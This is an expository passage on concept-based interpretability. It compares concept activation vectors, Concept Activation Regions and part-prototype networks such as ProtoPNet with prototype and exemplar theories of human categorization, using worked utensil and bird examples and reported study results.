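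The utensils show how much information fitting a concept vector can lose. Suppose an analyst puts the four spoons in the concept folder, and the other folder contains objects that average (0, 0). The difference of means is (3.5, 3.5). Using the four non-spoons by mistake would produce the same concept vector, because the two groups have the same average even though they share no utensils. An exemplar model would distinguish the two groups, since the new utensil at (2, 1) has a summed similarity of 0.737 to one and 0.057 to the other.

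Whether a method can discard its examples depends on how it measures similarity. If the similarity between **a** and an example **x** is their inner product, the sum over examples collapses:

**a** · **x**₁ + **a** · **x**₂ + … = **a** · (**x**₁ + **x**₂ + …).

One vector can now replace all the stored examples. This doesn't work when similarity is an exponential function of distance, because the sum exp(−*d*(**a**, **x**₁)) + exp(−*d*(**a**, **x**₂)) + … depends on where each example lies, not only on their average. The kernel methods behind Crabbé and van der Schaar's concept regions use sums of this kind, so they have to keep examples.

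A linear support vector machine's vector is a weighted sum of a few particular training images, so the machine doesn't have to keep those images once it has the vector.

An example can therefore influence a concept without being stored. Poché and colleagues treat influence as a separate kind of explanation, which identifies the training inputs that most affected the finished model. The distinction also applies to people, whose prototype of a bird would be influenced by every bird that had gone into it, including those they had forgotten.

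### Prototypes against exemplars on photographs

Most laboratory experiments used simple shapes that varied along a few dimensions the experimenter had chosen. Neural networks let psychologists represent photographs as points in a space, so they could compare prototype and exemplar theories on more natural images.

Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of 10,000 small photographs. About fifty people sorted each photograph into one of ten categories, such as cat, ship or truck. The researchers described the images in five ways, including raw pixels and the final-layer activations of two image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet. They tested how well prototype and exemplar models predicted the share of people who chose each category.

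How the images were described mattered far more than which model was used. Both kinds of model predicted people's categorizations well from the two classifiers' activations and poorly from pixels. Within each description, the better prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model, with one comparison per category instead of a thousand. The preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (2019), claimed in its abstract that prototypes outperformed exemplars, but the published paper reported a tie.

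The classic prototype model, which measures plain distance to the category average, did worse than the exemplar model and the prototype models that matched it. These prototype models learned from human judgements how much weight to give each dimension. The most flexible learned separate weights for each category, ten times as many as the exemplar model had. Battleday and colleagues penalised the extra parameters in a second analysis, but the results changed little.

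They also raise a more serious worry, that activations from AlexNet and DenseNet may favour prototypes by construction, because the networks had learned to separate these ten categories with flat boundaries. They reply that the prototype and exemplar models also tied on pixels, which involve no training. This reply is rather weak, because both models predicted people's responses badly from pixels, so the tie is not much evidence for either.

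One way around the problem is to train the network and the category model together. *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning* (Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths, 2024) explains the framework that makes this possible. Prototype and exemplar models both estimate how densely a category fills each part of the space. A prototype model assumes one bell-shaped cloud around the average, an exemplar model puts a small cloud around each remembered member, and a mixture model is in between, with several clouds per category.

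Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*, replaced a network's last layer with such clouds and trained their centres together with the rest of the network. They trained it on 50,000 photographs with one correct label each and used the human judgements only for testing. The figures below are averages over ten runs of the All-CNN network. A lower error means a better match to the spread of people's answers.

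| Last layer | Centres per category | Accuracy | Error against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | none | 92.3% | 0.78 |
| Prototype | 1 | 92.3% | 0.55 |
| Mixture | best number tried | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| Exemplar | 5,000 | 92.1% | 0.57 |

About 10 centres per category gave the best match to people, and about 25 gave the best accuracy. Singh and colleagues take this as support for a middle ground between the two theories. The mixture row has an advantage over the others because only it reports the best of many settings. With a second network, ResNet, the three kinds of model scored almost the same, at 0.72, 0.72 and 0.74, and all did better than the ordinary layer, which scored 0.88.

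The labels "prototype" and "exemplar" also fit these models loosely. The 5,000 centres in the exemplar version start as the untrained network's activations for the training images, but they move during training, so they no longer correspond to particular photographs. Zhang and colleagues also use up to 500 "prototypes" for images of ten handwritten digits, or about fifty per digit. With that many, the number of centres is a setting, and neither theory's name describes the model very well.

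### The same contest inside a language model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared the two rules on vectors from LLaMA3-70B, a language model trained only on text. Because single words can be ambiguous, they showed the model a few dozen examples that paired descriptions with words, followed by a description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They recorded the activation vector just before the model produced the word.

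This gave them vectors for 962 everyday things in 23 categories, such as animals and food. They removed one thing at a time and tried to predict its category from the rest. The prototype rule chose the category whose average vector was nearest. The exemplar rule averaged exp(−β · distance) over each category's members, which is similar to Nosofsky's formula but without attention weights.

| Category labels | Prototype rule | Exemplar rule |
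|---|---|---|
| Newer set | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Original set | 92.4% | 88.6% |

The exemplar rule did worse even though the researchers tried values of β from a millionth to ten thousand and used the best one, 100. At that value, a member that is 0.05 further away than another counts for less than 1% as much, so the rule depended almost entirely on the closest neighbours. A few close neighbours can be unrepresentative, and averaging reduces their influence, which may explain the gap of three to four percentage points.

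Xu and colleagues scored the rules against category labels, not people's choices, so the gap doesn't show that people use prototypes. They also dropped things that belonged to more than one category, which are the items people hesitate over and where typicality matters most. The gap doesn't show that the model uses prototypes either, because the researchers applied both rules from outside and didn't test whether the model does anything similar when it writes about animals.

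### Why the two theories become hard to tell apart

Some simple algebra explains part of the convergence. Let **p** be the average of a category's members, and let *V* be their average squared distance from **p**. For any new point **a**, the average squared distance to the members is

‖**a** − **p**‖² + *V*.

If the members lie close together, or if similarity falls off slowly, an exemplar model's answer depends on little more than this average. Then, if two categories have the same size and the same *V*, both theories predict the category with the nearer prototype. The spoons and the non-spoons have the same prototype and the same *V* of 8.5, so an exemplar model can separate them only by giving extra weight to close neighbours. That extra weight shrinks as sensitivity falls, which is why the model's answer moved towards 0.5.

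In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the same thing tends to happen even when the members are far apart. If they vary independently along many dimensions, the differences largely even out, and a new point is nearly the same distance from every member. Few members are then close enough to get extra weight.

Flat boundaries are also less restrictive in high-dimensional spaces. On the utensils' plane, no straight line separates spoons from non-spoons. Suppose we add a third axis, (size − 3.5) × (woodenness − 3.5), which is positive when size and woodenness are both above or both below 3.5. The spoons average 4.25 on this axis and the non-spoons −4.25, so the prototypes no longer coincide. The new utensil at (2, 1) scores 3.75, and a prototype model classifies it as a spoon. The added feature makes the irregular category regular, and training a network to sort spoons encourages it to learn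 such a feature.

Battleday and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with artificial categories. When categories were complicated and had few dimensions, as in most laboratory studies, exemplar models gained an advantage as the number of training items grew. With many dimensions and many training items, the two kinds of model performed equally well.

Sorting accuracy in such a space is therefore a poor way to decide between the theories, and other behaviour might be a better test. Exemplar models use the same stored items to explain how people recognise things they have seen before. A comparable test for a network would check whether it treats two images differently when both are equally far from a category's average but only one was in the training set.

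## Concepts as regions of activation space

Prototype and exemplar theories both depend on a space in which people can measure how similar things are. In *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors based his own theory on such a space and treated concepts as regions of it.

### Conceptual spaces and convexity

The axes of a conceptual space are quality dimensions, the respects in which people judge things to be alike or different, such as temperature, weight or brightness. Dimensions that only occur together form a domain. Hue, saturation and brightness form the domain of colour, for example, because nothing can have a hue without also having a brightness. A property such as "red" is a region within a single domain. A concept such as "apple" combines regions from several domains, with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how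 the regions are correlated. These correlations can accommodate Medin and Shoben's finding that people expect large spoons to be wooden.

Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties correspond to convex regions, which contain every point on the straight line between any two of their points. If two shades both count as red, every shade between them should too. He argued that convex regions make concepts easier to learn and remember, because a few examples of a concept are enough to show that everything between them also belongs to it.

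Nearest-prototype sorting produces regions of this kind. With two prototypes the boundary is flat, as it is for a difference-of-means CAV. With more than two, the points closest to **p** are those on its side of the boundary with each other prototype. Each side is convex, and the overlap of convex regions is convex, so the rule divides the whole space into convex cells, one per prototype. This division is called a Voronoi diagram. A person who remembers ten colour prototypes can therefore sort every colour into one of ten categories.

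The result holds for straight-line distance. With city-block distance, which the generalized context model often uses, boundaries can bend and the cells may not be convex. Boundaries also curve if each category has its own dimension weights, as in the most flexible prototype models that Battleday and colleagues fitted.

Gärdenfors placed conceptual spaces between the symbols of logic and the activations of neural networks. Lieto, Chella and Frixione (2017), in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures*, recommend them as a common language for AI systems that combine symbols and neural networks. They mention systems that use conceptual spaces for fast sorting by typical traits and symbolic representations for slow, explicit reasoning. But the axes of a conceptual space are qualities that people notice, while the axes of an activation space come from training and need not match any such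 quality. It is therefore an open question whether human concepts correspond to convex regions of activation space.

### Concept Activation Regions, step by step

Crabbé and van der Schaar give a reason to doubt that a flat boundary will always separate a concept's examples from everything else. Suppose the last hidden layer feeds a linear output layer with the classes tiger, lion, cow and zebra. Training then pushes the network to place a flat boundary between any two classes. It doesn't do this for "striped", because the network isn't trained on that label. The tigers and zebras could end up in opposite corners of a square, with the lions and cows in the other two, like the spoons and non-spoons among the eight utensils.

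They replace the flat boundary with a smoothness assumption. The space divides into a region where the concept is mostly present and a region where it is mostly absent, and two nearby points in a densely populated part of the space fall in the same region. A flat boundary is one way to satisfy this. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect equal numbers of positive and negative examples, typically 200 of each, and compute their activation vectors.
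2. Choose a kernel κ(**a**, **x**), a function that measures how close two vectors are. Crabbé and van der Schaar mostly use a radial kernel, which depends only on distance: κ(**a**, **x**) = exp(−γ²‖**a** − **x**‖²).
3. Fit a support vector classifier with this kernel. The concept region consists of the points where its score is positive.
4. For each class, calculate the TCAR score, the fraction of the class's inputs whose activation vectors fall inside the region. If 45 of 50 zebra pictures fall in the "striped" region, the score is 0.9.

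A similar score compares two concepts, dividing the number of inputs in both regions by the number in at least one.

Unlike TCAV, TCAR doesn't involve the network's later layers, so it can show that zebras lie in the striped region but not that being there makes the network call them zebras. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) classes TCAR as concept detection, which tests whether a model's internal representations retain information about a concept.

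### Summing similarities to stored cases

The score of the support vector classifier is

*s*(**a**) = Σᵢ αᵢ κ(**a**, **x**ᵢ) − Σⱼ αⱼ κ(**a**, **x**ⱼ) + β,

where *i* runs over the positive examples, *j* over the negative ones, no α is negative, and β is a constant. Apart from β, the score is a weighted sum of similarities to stored cases. In an exemplar model, the probability of a category exceeds one half exactly when its summed similarity is larger than its rival's. So if every α is 1 and β is 0, the two models draw the same boundary, provided they use the same similarity function.

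The utensils provide an example of such a region. Let the kernel be exp(−0.5*d*²), where *d* is straight-line distance, and let every utensil have a weight of 1. The new utensil at (2, 1) is at distance 1 from two of the spoons, and each contributes exp(−0.5), or 0.607. The other six utensils add almost nothing, so the score is about 1.2 and the classifier counts the new utensil as a spoon. The point (3.5, 3.5) is midway between the spoons at (2, 2) and (5, 5), but its score is 0 because it is just as close to the non-spoons. The region contains both spoons but not the point halfway between them, so it isn't convex.

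The gap extends beyond that one point. The classifier also counts (4, 6) as a spoon, with a score of 0.41, but the midpoint between (4, 6) and the spoon at (2, 2) is (3, 4), which scores −0.24. Because the utensils are arranged symmetrically, the region consists of two blocks, one where size and woodenness are both below 3.5 and one where both are above it. Fitting the weights with a support vector classifier, instead of setting them to 1, would change little. It would keep all eight utensils, with weights of about 0.75 for the four nearest the middle and 0.72 for the others.

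Crabbé and van der Schaar also derive a concept vector from a region. They take a point's average closeness to the positive examples, subtract its average closeness to the negative examples, without weighting either set, and use the direction in which this difference rises fastest. With a plain inner product as the kernel, the direction is the same everywhere and equals the average positive example minus the average negative one. With a radial kernel, it depends on the point. For the utensils, it points along about (−0.63, 0.60) at (2, 1) and along (0.63, −0.60) at (5, 6). These directions are exact opposites, which helps explain why no single vector can represent "spoon" on this plane.

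### Where the match with exemplar theory fails

The basic exemplar model counts every memory equally, whereas the classifier's weights are learned. Unrestricted weights can override similarity. Suppose a positive and a negative example have a similarity of 0.99, and the weighted sum of similarities has to be 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Weights of 100 and −100 achieve this, but the resulting classifier would be useless for new cases. Crabbé and van der Schaar used their software's default settings, which cap each weight at 1.

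Like its linear counterpart, the classifier depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. A person who remembered birds in this way might remember the penguin and forget the robin. This saves computation, but it caused a problem when Crabbé and van der Schaar tried to measure which pixels mattered for a concept. A radial kernel falls off so quickly that the importance scores often vanished for inputs that weren't near a support vector. For this purpose they went back to summing over all the examples, which is closer to exemplar theory.

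Subtracting similarities also has a different effect from dividing them, as an exemplar model does. When similarities are subtracted, a score near 0 can mean that the evidence is balanced, as at (3.5, 3.5), or that there is hardly any. A huge wooden paddle at (12, 12) scores almost exactly 0 because it is far from every remembered utensil. An exemplar model would call the paddle a spoon with near certainty, because its similarity to the nearest spoon, though tiny, is still vastly larger than its similarity to any non-spoon.

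### Two meanings of "region"

Gärdenfors's regions are convex and fit naturally with prototypes. Concept Activation Regions can have any shape and can consist of several separate pieces, and they work more like exemplar models. A concept activation vector (CAV) also defines a region, everything on one side of its hyperplane, which is convex but unbounded.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as one concept. Suppose a person has four prototypes, at (1.5, 1.5), (5.5, 5.5), (1.5, 5.5) and (5.5, 1.5). The Voronoi cells are four blocks divided at 3.5 on each axis, and the two spoon cells together form exactly the region the radial classifier found. A defender of convexity could say that "spoon" covers two natural concepts, small metal spoons for eating and large wooden ones for stirring. Alternatively, the plane may lack a relevant dimension. With the third axis that let a prototype model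 sort the utensils, the spoons would lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a convex region.

Whether a region is convex thus depends on the axes. Gärdenfors's claim is testable only if researchers settle the quality dimensions before looking at the concepts. A non-convex region in a network doesn't refute it, because the layer may not contain the right dimensions. The fitting method may also cause the non-convexity, since a narrow radial kernel produces separate regions around the positive examples even where no negative example lies between them.

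Another difference is that the axes of a conceptual space have meanings, so rotating them would mix, for example, weight with temperature. A radial kernel uses only distances, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the activation space doesn't change the region or the TCAR scores. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this and regard it as a requirement, since two layers with the same geometry should get the same explanation. Rotation also leaves the scores from a difference-of-means CAV unchanged, because it turns the vector and the gradient together. Rescaling can affect both methods. Multiplying one unit's activations by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but it changes distances and so possibly the region.

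### The 2022 experiments

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested small networks on handwritten digits and heartbeats, and a larger image network on the 200 bird species. They correlated each score with the true share of a class's members that have the concept.

| Data | Concepts | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4, such as "loop" | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 4 kinds of abnormal beat | 0.99 | 0.74 |
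| Birds | 112 attributes | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison favours TCAR because TCAR's score is the share of a class that the classifier counts as having the concept, which must match the true share if the classifier is accurate. TCAV scores linked American crows with yellow wings, which is wrong as a description of crows, but moving a crow's activations towards "yellow wings" could still raise the network's score for crows.

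The curved classifiers sorted unseen examples more accurately than linear ones, especially in later layers, and reached about 93% on the birds in the last hidden layer. From this and the TCAR scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar infer that the networks learned the concepts as intended. But they had deliberately chosen concepts tied to the classes. The digits 0, 6, 8 and 9 have loops, and the majority vote had tied the bird attributes to species. If a network only grouped each digit into its own cluster, a flexible classifier could still find "loop" as the union of four clusters, just as it could find "0, 3, 5 or 7". A comparison with arbitrary groups of classes would show how much of the accuracy is specific to the concepts.

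In their main application, a network learned to predict deaths from prostate cancer using records of 171,942 men. Classifiers recovered the doctors' five-point grade from the last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy. The grade was not one of the network's inputs, but the two scores that determine it were. These classifiers also used a linear kernel, so the result is not evidence that concepts need curved regions.

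### Regions in more recent models

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a study of how to make image generators forget concepts, looks for concept regions in the activation space of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The researchers wrote 50 prompts for each of ten concepts from the same templates, changing only the concept word. Halfway through generation, the activations for each concept formed a concentrated cluster, and the researchers conclude that each concept corresponds to a coherent region. Such compact clusters would fit a prototype with a radius and a Concept Activation Region equally well. The test is also easy, because all 50 prompts for a concept contain the same word. Activations for a property such as "striped", which prompts can express through tigers, deckchairs or pyjamas, would be more likely to scatter.

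Sparse autoencoder reconstructions can fill either a cone or a bounded shape with the features at its corners, and both are convex. A group of features with corners at the spoons (1, 1) and (6, 6) would therefore also cover (3.5, 3.5), which is in the gap between the two blocks of spoons. To leave out the gap, an autoencoder would need a separate group for each block.

### Linear separability in human learning

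Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, ran four experiments and found no evidence that having to separate concepts with a flat boundary is a major constraint on how people classify. If people did find concepts easier to learn when a flat boundary could separate them, that would be a psychological reason to look for such concepts in networks.

Their fourth experiment used photographs of faces that varied in hair colour, hair length and type of smile, with two values for each feature. People learned one of two pairs of categories.

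| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable | 001, 010, 100 | 110, 101, 011 |
| Not linearly separable | 001, 011, 100 | 110, 010, 101 |

In the first pair, an item belongs to B if it has at least two 1s. No weighted sum of the features separates the categories in the second pair. Changing 010 to 011 moves an item from B to A, so the third feature would have to count towards A, but changing 100 to 101 moves an item from A to B, so the same feature would also have to count against A. On average, members of the same category share as many features in one pair as in the other, and so do members of opposite categories. Neither pair should therefore be easier simply because its categories are more distinct.

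The evidence was thin, because only 16 people studied each pair of categories, and only 11 of the 32 reached the standard of two rounds without errors. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, repeated the experiment with 270 students, geometric shapes and more training. People found the inseparable categories easier, answering correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% for the separable ones. The context model, with *s* set to 0.2 as before, predicts averages of 78% and 73%. It predicts higher accuracy on the inseparable categories because they contain two pairs of items that belong to the same category and differ in only one feature, while the separable categories contain no such pairs.

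But the exemplar account doesn't explain everything. After learning the separable categories, people saw the prototypes, 000 and 111, for the first time. The context model predicts that they would categorize each correctly 83% of the time, but they did so 54% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

Other studies have found that linearly separable categories are easier to learn. *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997) reports that a preference for them may be stronger when categories are more distinct and have more members. Levering and colleagues accept that their result may not extend to such categories, which are probably more like the category "bird" than a set of six geometric shapes is.

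These experiments weaken one argument for linear probes, but they don't show that linear probes will fail. The categories are not linearly separable in the features the experimenters chose. Someone who learns the categories may represent the shapes with additional dimensions that make the categories linearly separable, and a network's later layers may do the same. When a linear probe fails, the layer may still contain the concept in a form that only a curved boundary can pick out.

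Crabbé and van der Schaar found some of the largest gains from curved probes in the last hidden layer. Only a linear output layer follows it, so each class score changes at a constant rate along any direction. The network can give tigers and zebras high scores for their own classes, but no class score can depend on whether an input lies inside a curved "striped" region, even if a probe finds one.

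## Whether part-prototype networks use prototypes or exemplars

Researchers fit concept vectors and concept regions to a network that is already trained, whereas a part-prototype network is built to compare images with examples. It compares patches of an image with patch vectors learned in training, then adds up the similarities to classify the image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the first of these networks, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. When ProtoPNet identifies a clay-coloured sparrow, its explanation shows the bird's head beside the head of a sparrow from the training photographs. The name suggests prototype theory, but classifying a bird by its likeness to a remembered one sounds like exemplar theory.

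### Inside ProtoPNet

The version for the 200 bird species works as follows:

1. A convolutional network, a type that applies the same filters all over an image, turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of patch vectors. Each of these 49 vectors describes one area of the photograph with 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. Each species has ten units, which makes 2,000 in total. A unit contains one vector **p**, of the same length as a patch vector.
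3. For every patch, the unit computes the squared distance *d*² between **p** and the patch vector and converts it into a similarity, log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)). The small positive number ε prevents division by zero when the two vectors are identical.
4. The unit's output is the highest of its 49 similarities, so it measures how strongly a part is present anywhere in the photograph.
5. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the outputs of all the units, and the network picks the species with the highest score.

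An invented example has two species, two units per species and patch vectors of two numbers. A photograph has three patches: a head at (1, 2.5), a wing at (4, 2) and background at (0, 0). The value of ε is 0.0001.

| Unit | Vector | Nearest patch | *d*² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | (1, 3) | Head | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Woodpecker wing | (4, 1) | Wing | 1 | 0.69 |
| Sparrow head | (2, 4) | Head | 3.25 | 0.27 |
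| Sparrow wing | (6, 2) | Wing | 4 | 0.22 |

Each unit has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other. The woodpecker's score is 1.61 + 0.69 − 0.5 × (0.27 + 0.22) = 2.06, and the sparrow's is −0.66.

The similarity rises very steeply near the unit's vector. In one published example, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 and its wing 4.392. These scores require *d*² to be below about 0.0015 for the head and 0.013 for the wing, whatever the value of ε. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli et al., 2022) describes an alternative, exp(−γ*d*²), which has the same form as the radial kernel in Concept Activation Regions.

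Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its patch vectors and its units together, with the weights fixed at 1 and −0.5. It minimises the classification error plus two further terms:

- **Cluster cost:** for each training photograph, take the smallest squared distance between any of its patches and any unit of its own species, then average over the photographs. Minimising this draws each photograph towards at least one unit of its species.
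- **Separation cost:** do the same with the units of all the other species and put a minus sign in front. Minimising this pushes patches away from the units of other species.

The second stage, projection, replaces each unit's vector with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species. The third stage trains only the output weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero so that the network relies less on ruling species out. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design.

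### The case for exemplars

After projection, each unit's vector is exactly the vector of one patch in one training photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a "built-in case-based reasoning process". ProtoPNet uses the stored patches to calculate its answer. This makes their claim stronger than the one behind the explanation that showed a leopard beside training cheetahs, since that network classified the leopard without comparing it to the cheetahs.

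With the weights of the first stage, a species' score is the summed similarity to its own stored patches minus half the summed similarity to those of all other species. Apart from the factor of one half, this score has the same form as the one that defines a concept region, which matches an exemplar model when every stored case counts equally.

### The case for prototypes

The training set has about 30 photographs per species, and each produces 49 patches, so there are nearly 1,500 patches per species. ProtoPNet keeps ten of these, whereas an exemplar model would keep most of the 1,500 and would not adjust them once stored.

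The cluster cost alone would also move each unit to the mean of the patches nearest to it, because the mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to those patches. Projection then moves the unit to the nearest real patch. A point's average squared distance to a group increases with its distance from the group's mean, so the patch nearest the mean is also the closest to the others overall. With only the cluster cost, projection would therefore select the most central patch of the group, which is roughly what people mean by a typical example.

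However, the separation cost and the negative weights favour patches that other species lack, so a unit may end up at a distinctive patch instead of a central one. Prototype theory can accommodate this, since Rosch and Mervis also held that an item is less typical the more it overlaps with other categories.

The order of training also matters, because the network learns to classify birds before any unit corresponds to a real patch. Chen and colleagues prove, for a version without negative weights, that projection cannot change a correct answer if it moves the vectors only slightly and the scores of the two leading species are far enough apart. With ten units per species, the proof requires a gap of at least 13.9 points, which is large given that a good head match and a good wing match had a combined similarity of 10.9. But the theorem is meant to show that a real patch can replace a learned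 vector without much effect on classification, whereas exemplar theory has no learned vector to replace.

### Parts that no single bird has

In both prototype and exemplar theories, people compare whole items, but ProtoPNet compares parts. Its ten units for a class may come from ten different photographs, and the network doesn't store which parts occurred together.

In a hypothetical species, males have red heads and red wings, and females have brown heads and brown wings. The network has a unit for each of the four parts. A matching part gets a similarity of 5 and a non-matching one 0.5, and all the weights are 1. A male scores 5 + 5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11. A bird with a red head and brown wings, a combination that doesn't occur in the species, also scores 11. The context model, with one male and one female in memory and *s* set to 0.2, gives the male a summed similarity of 1 + 0.04 = 1.04 and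 the mixed bird only 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. ProtoPNet adds the matches instead of multiplying them as the exemplar model does, so it is insensitive to combinations of parts.

In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review 53 papers on part-prototype networks. One of the open problems they list is the failure to capture relations between detected parts. They use "prototype" in the strict sense for a whole object and "part-prototype" for a piece of one.

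A different psychological theory may therefore be the better match. Irving Biederman proposed in *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) that people recognise an object by dividing it into simple volumes, such as cylinders and bricks, and noting how they are arranged. For example, a cylinder with a curved handle is a mug if the handle is on the side and a pail if it is over the top. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues cite this theory in *PIP-Net* as the model for their part-prototype network.

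ProtoPNet resembles Biederman's theory only in its use of parts. Biederman's parts come from a small, fixed set of shapes, and colour and texture matter little to them, whereas a unit in ProtoPNet may respond to either. ProtoPNet's sum over parts also leaves out their arrangement, which is what distinguishes a mug from a pail. ProtoPNet is perhaps best described as a set of small prototype models, one for each part. It adds up their results and displays every prototype as a real example.

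### Typicality, new examples and missing units

The theories predict different effects when somebody changes what the model has seen or stored.

| | Prototype model | Exemplar model | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most typical member | Nearest to the average | Similar to many stored members | Has patches close to the most heavily weighted units |
| A new example arrives | The average shifts slightly | It joins the stored members at once | Nothing changes until someone retrains the network |
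| One stored item disappears | The category loses its summary | Little changes if similar members remain | The evidence for one part disappears |

ProtoPNet scores an image patch by its distance from a stored vector, so no head can match better than the stored head itself. This avoids a problem with concept directions, where the score keeps rising as a patch moves further along the direction. But ProtoPNet's score would still be a poor typicality rating. A robin photographed from behind loses the points for its face, although people would call it an ordinary robin in an awkward pose.

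ProtoPNet behaves little like a memory when it is given new examples. Repeating the projection with extra photographs would change nothing, because each unit is already at distance zero from a training patch. If the projection were repeated from the vectors as they were before projection, a unit would end up on a different patch only if one of the new patches were closer than the old one.

Removing the woodpecker-head unit from the invented example leaves the woodpecker with 0.69 − 0.25 = 0.45 points and the sparrow with 0.49 − 0.35 = 0.14. The answer is still right, but the margin falls from 2.72 to 0.30.

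Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) ran a similar test on trained networks in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They kept only the most active units for each photograph and checked whether the decision stayed the same. ProtoPNet needed relatively few units. ProtoPool, a descendant of ProtoPNet in which species share one pool of 202 units, made the same decision in only 12% of cases with ten units and 39% with a hundred. Its decisions depend on many weak similarities, like those of an exemplar model with low sensitivity, even though it stores far fewer vectors than ProtoPNet.

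### Redesigns that change the match

ProtoTree arranges the units in a decision tree. At each node, the network tests whether a learned patch is present in the image and follows one of two branches depending on the result, until it reaches a species. A complete path resembles a definition, with some parts required and others forbidden, and a species at the end of several paths has several alternative definitions. This moves the network towards the classical theory, although each condition still depends on similarity to a learned patch. In training, the image follows both branches with different weights, so the conditions become strict only when researchers convert the tree afterwards.

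PIP-Net stores no patch vectors. Each channel of the network's output is a unit, and training encourages every patch to activate exactly one unit. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues make two altered versions of a photograph, for instance by changing its colours, that people would still find similar, and train the network to assign matching patches to the same unit. The training patches shown to users are illustrations chosen afterwards, and the network does not use them when classifying an image. Such a unit resembles an attribute in a concept bottleneck model, except that it has no name.

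All of PIP-Net's output weights are zero or positive, so an image with none of the relevant parts scores near zero for every species and the network can decline to answer. An exemplar model that divides an item's similarity to one category by its total similarity to all categories can't do this, so it would confidently call a huge wooden paddle a spoon. But PIP-Net detects only whether a part is present, so it can't tell two classes apart by how many times the part occurs.

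Sharing units between species, as ProtoPool does, weakens the exemplar reading, because a shared unit no longer represents a remembered member of one category. Elhadri and colleagues also list a design in which each unit is the average vector of a cluster of patches, which is the plainest form of prototype theory. Another design they list, ProtoConcepts, shows several patches for each unit. Most of these changes reduce the number of units, partly because nobody can read an explanation with 2,000 of them, whereas a design based on exemplar theory would have more.

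### Do people see the resemblance?

ProtoPNet's explanations work only if patches that are close in activation space also look alike to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that patches can be close without looking alike, and can look alike without being close. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice, and a unit that had matched a bird's head then matched its stomach with high similarity. The network still identified the species correctly.

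In the other experiment, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files. For test photographs of those species, the similarity to a unit fell sharply when they used the uncompressed version, although the two versions look nearly identical. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, but its explanation pointed to a part of a bird. This result is more worrying than the one with noise, which was designed to disrupt the network, because real datasets often combine images from several sources that may have been compressed differently.

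In *HIVE*, a set of studies with 50 participants each, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' scores. The correlation for ProtoTree was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in two studies were −0.25 (*p* = 0.49) and −0.52 (*p* = 0.12). These *p*-values imply that each rank correlation used only about ten pairs of values, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship in either direction.

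The participants also rated predictions without seeing the names of the species. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each shown with its explanation, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, while guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

Davoodi and colleagues criticised this design, mainly because people interpret fine-grained rating scales differently and because ProtoPNet's rectangles cover more of the image than the unit responds to. They outlined the active area rather than drawing a rectangle, and asked simpler questions about six networks, using images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. The table shows four of the networks. They didn't ask participants to predict ProtoTree's decisions, because its tree structure didn't fit the procedure.

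| Network | Patch is a good example of a part | Patch and matched region are alike | People predicted the network's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

TesNet, which trains the units of each species to point in perpendicular directions, has patches that people nearly always find sensible, but fewer than half of its matches look right to them. So a network can store good examples without using them as a person would. The HIVE studies had also pointed to a gap between similarity as people judge it and as the networks compute it, but they covered only two part-prototype networks.

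The high figures in the last column are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. The explanations listed a species number and a confidence level beside each unit, and the researchers had removed the cases in which the ten most active units weren't enough to reproduce the decision. A person could often find the answer by noting which species number appeared most often, without looking at the birds.

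### What one patch leads a user to expect

Projection sets where a unit's vector lies, but the rest of the network determines which other patches lie near it. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues give the example of clip-art pictures in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. If training moves pictures of the same class towards the same units, the network could learn one unit for both suns and dogs. If projection then chose a sun, the user would see a sun and have no reason to expect the unit to respond to dogs.

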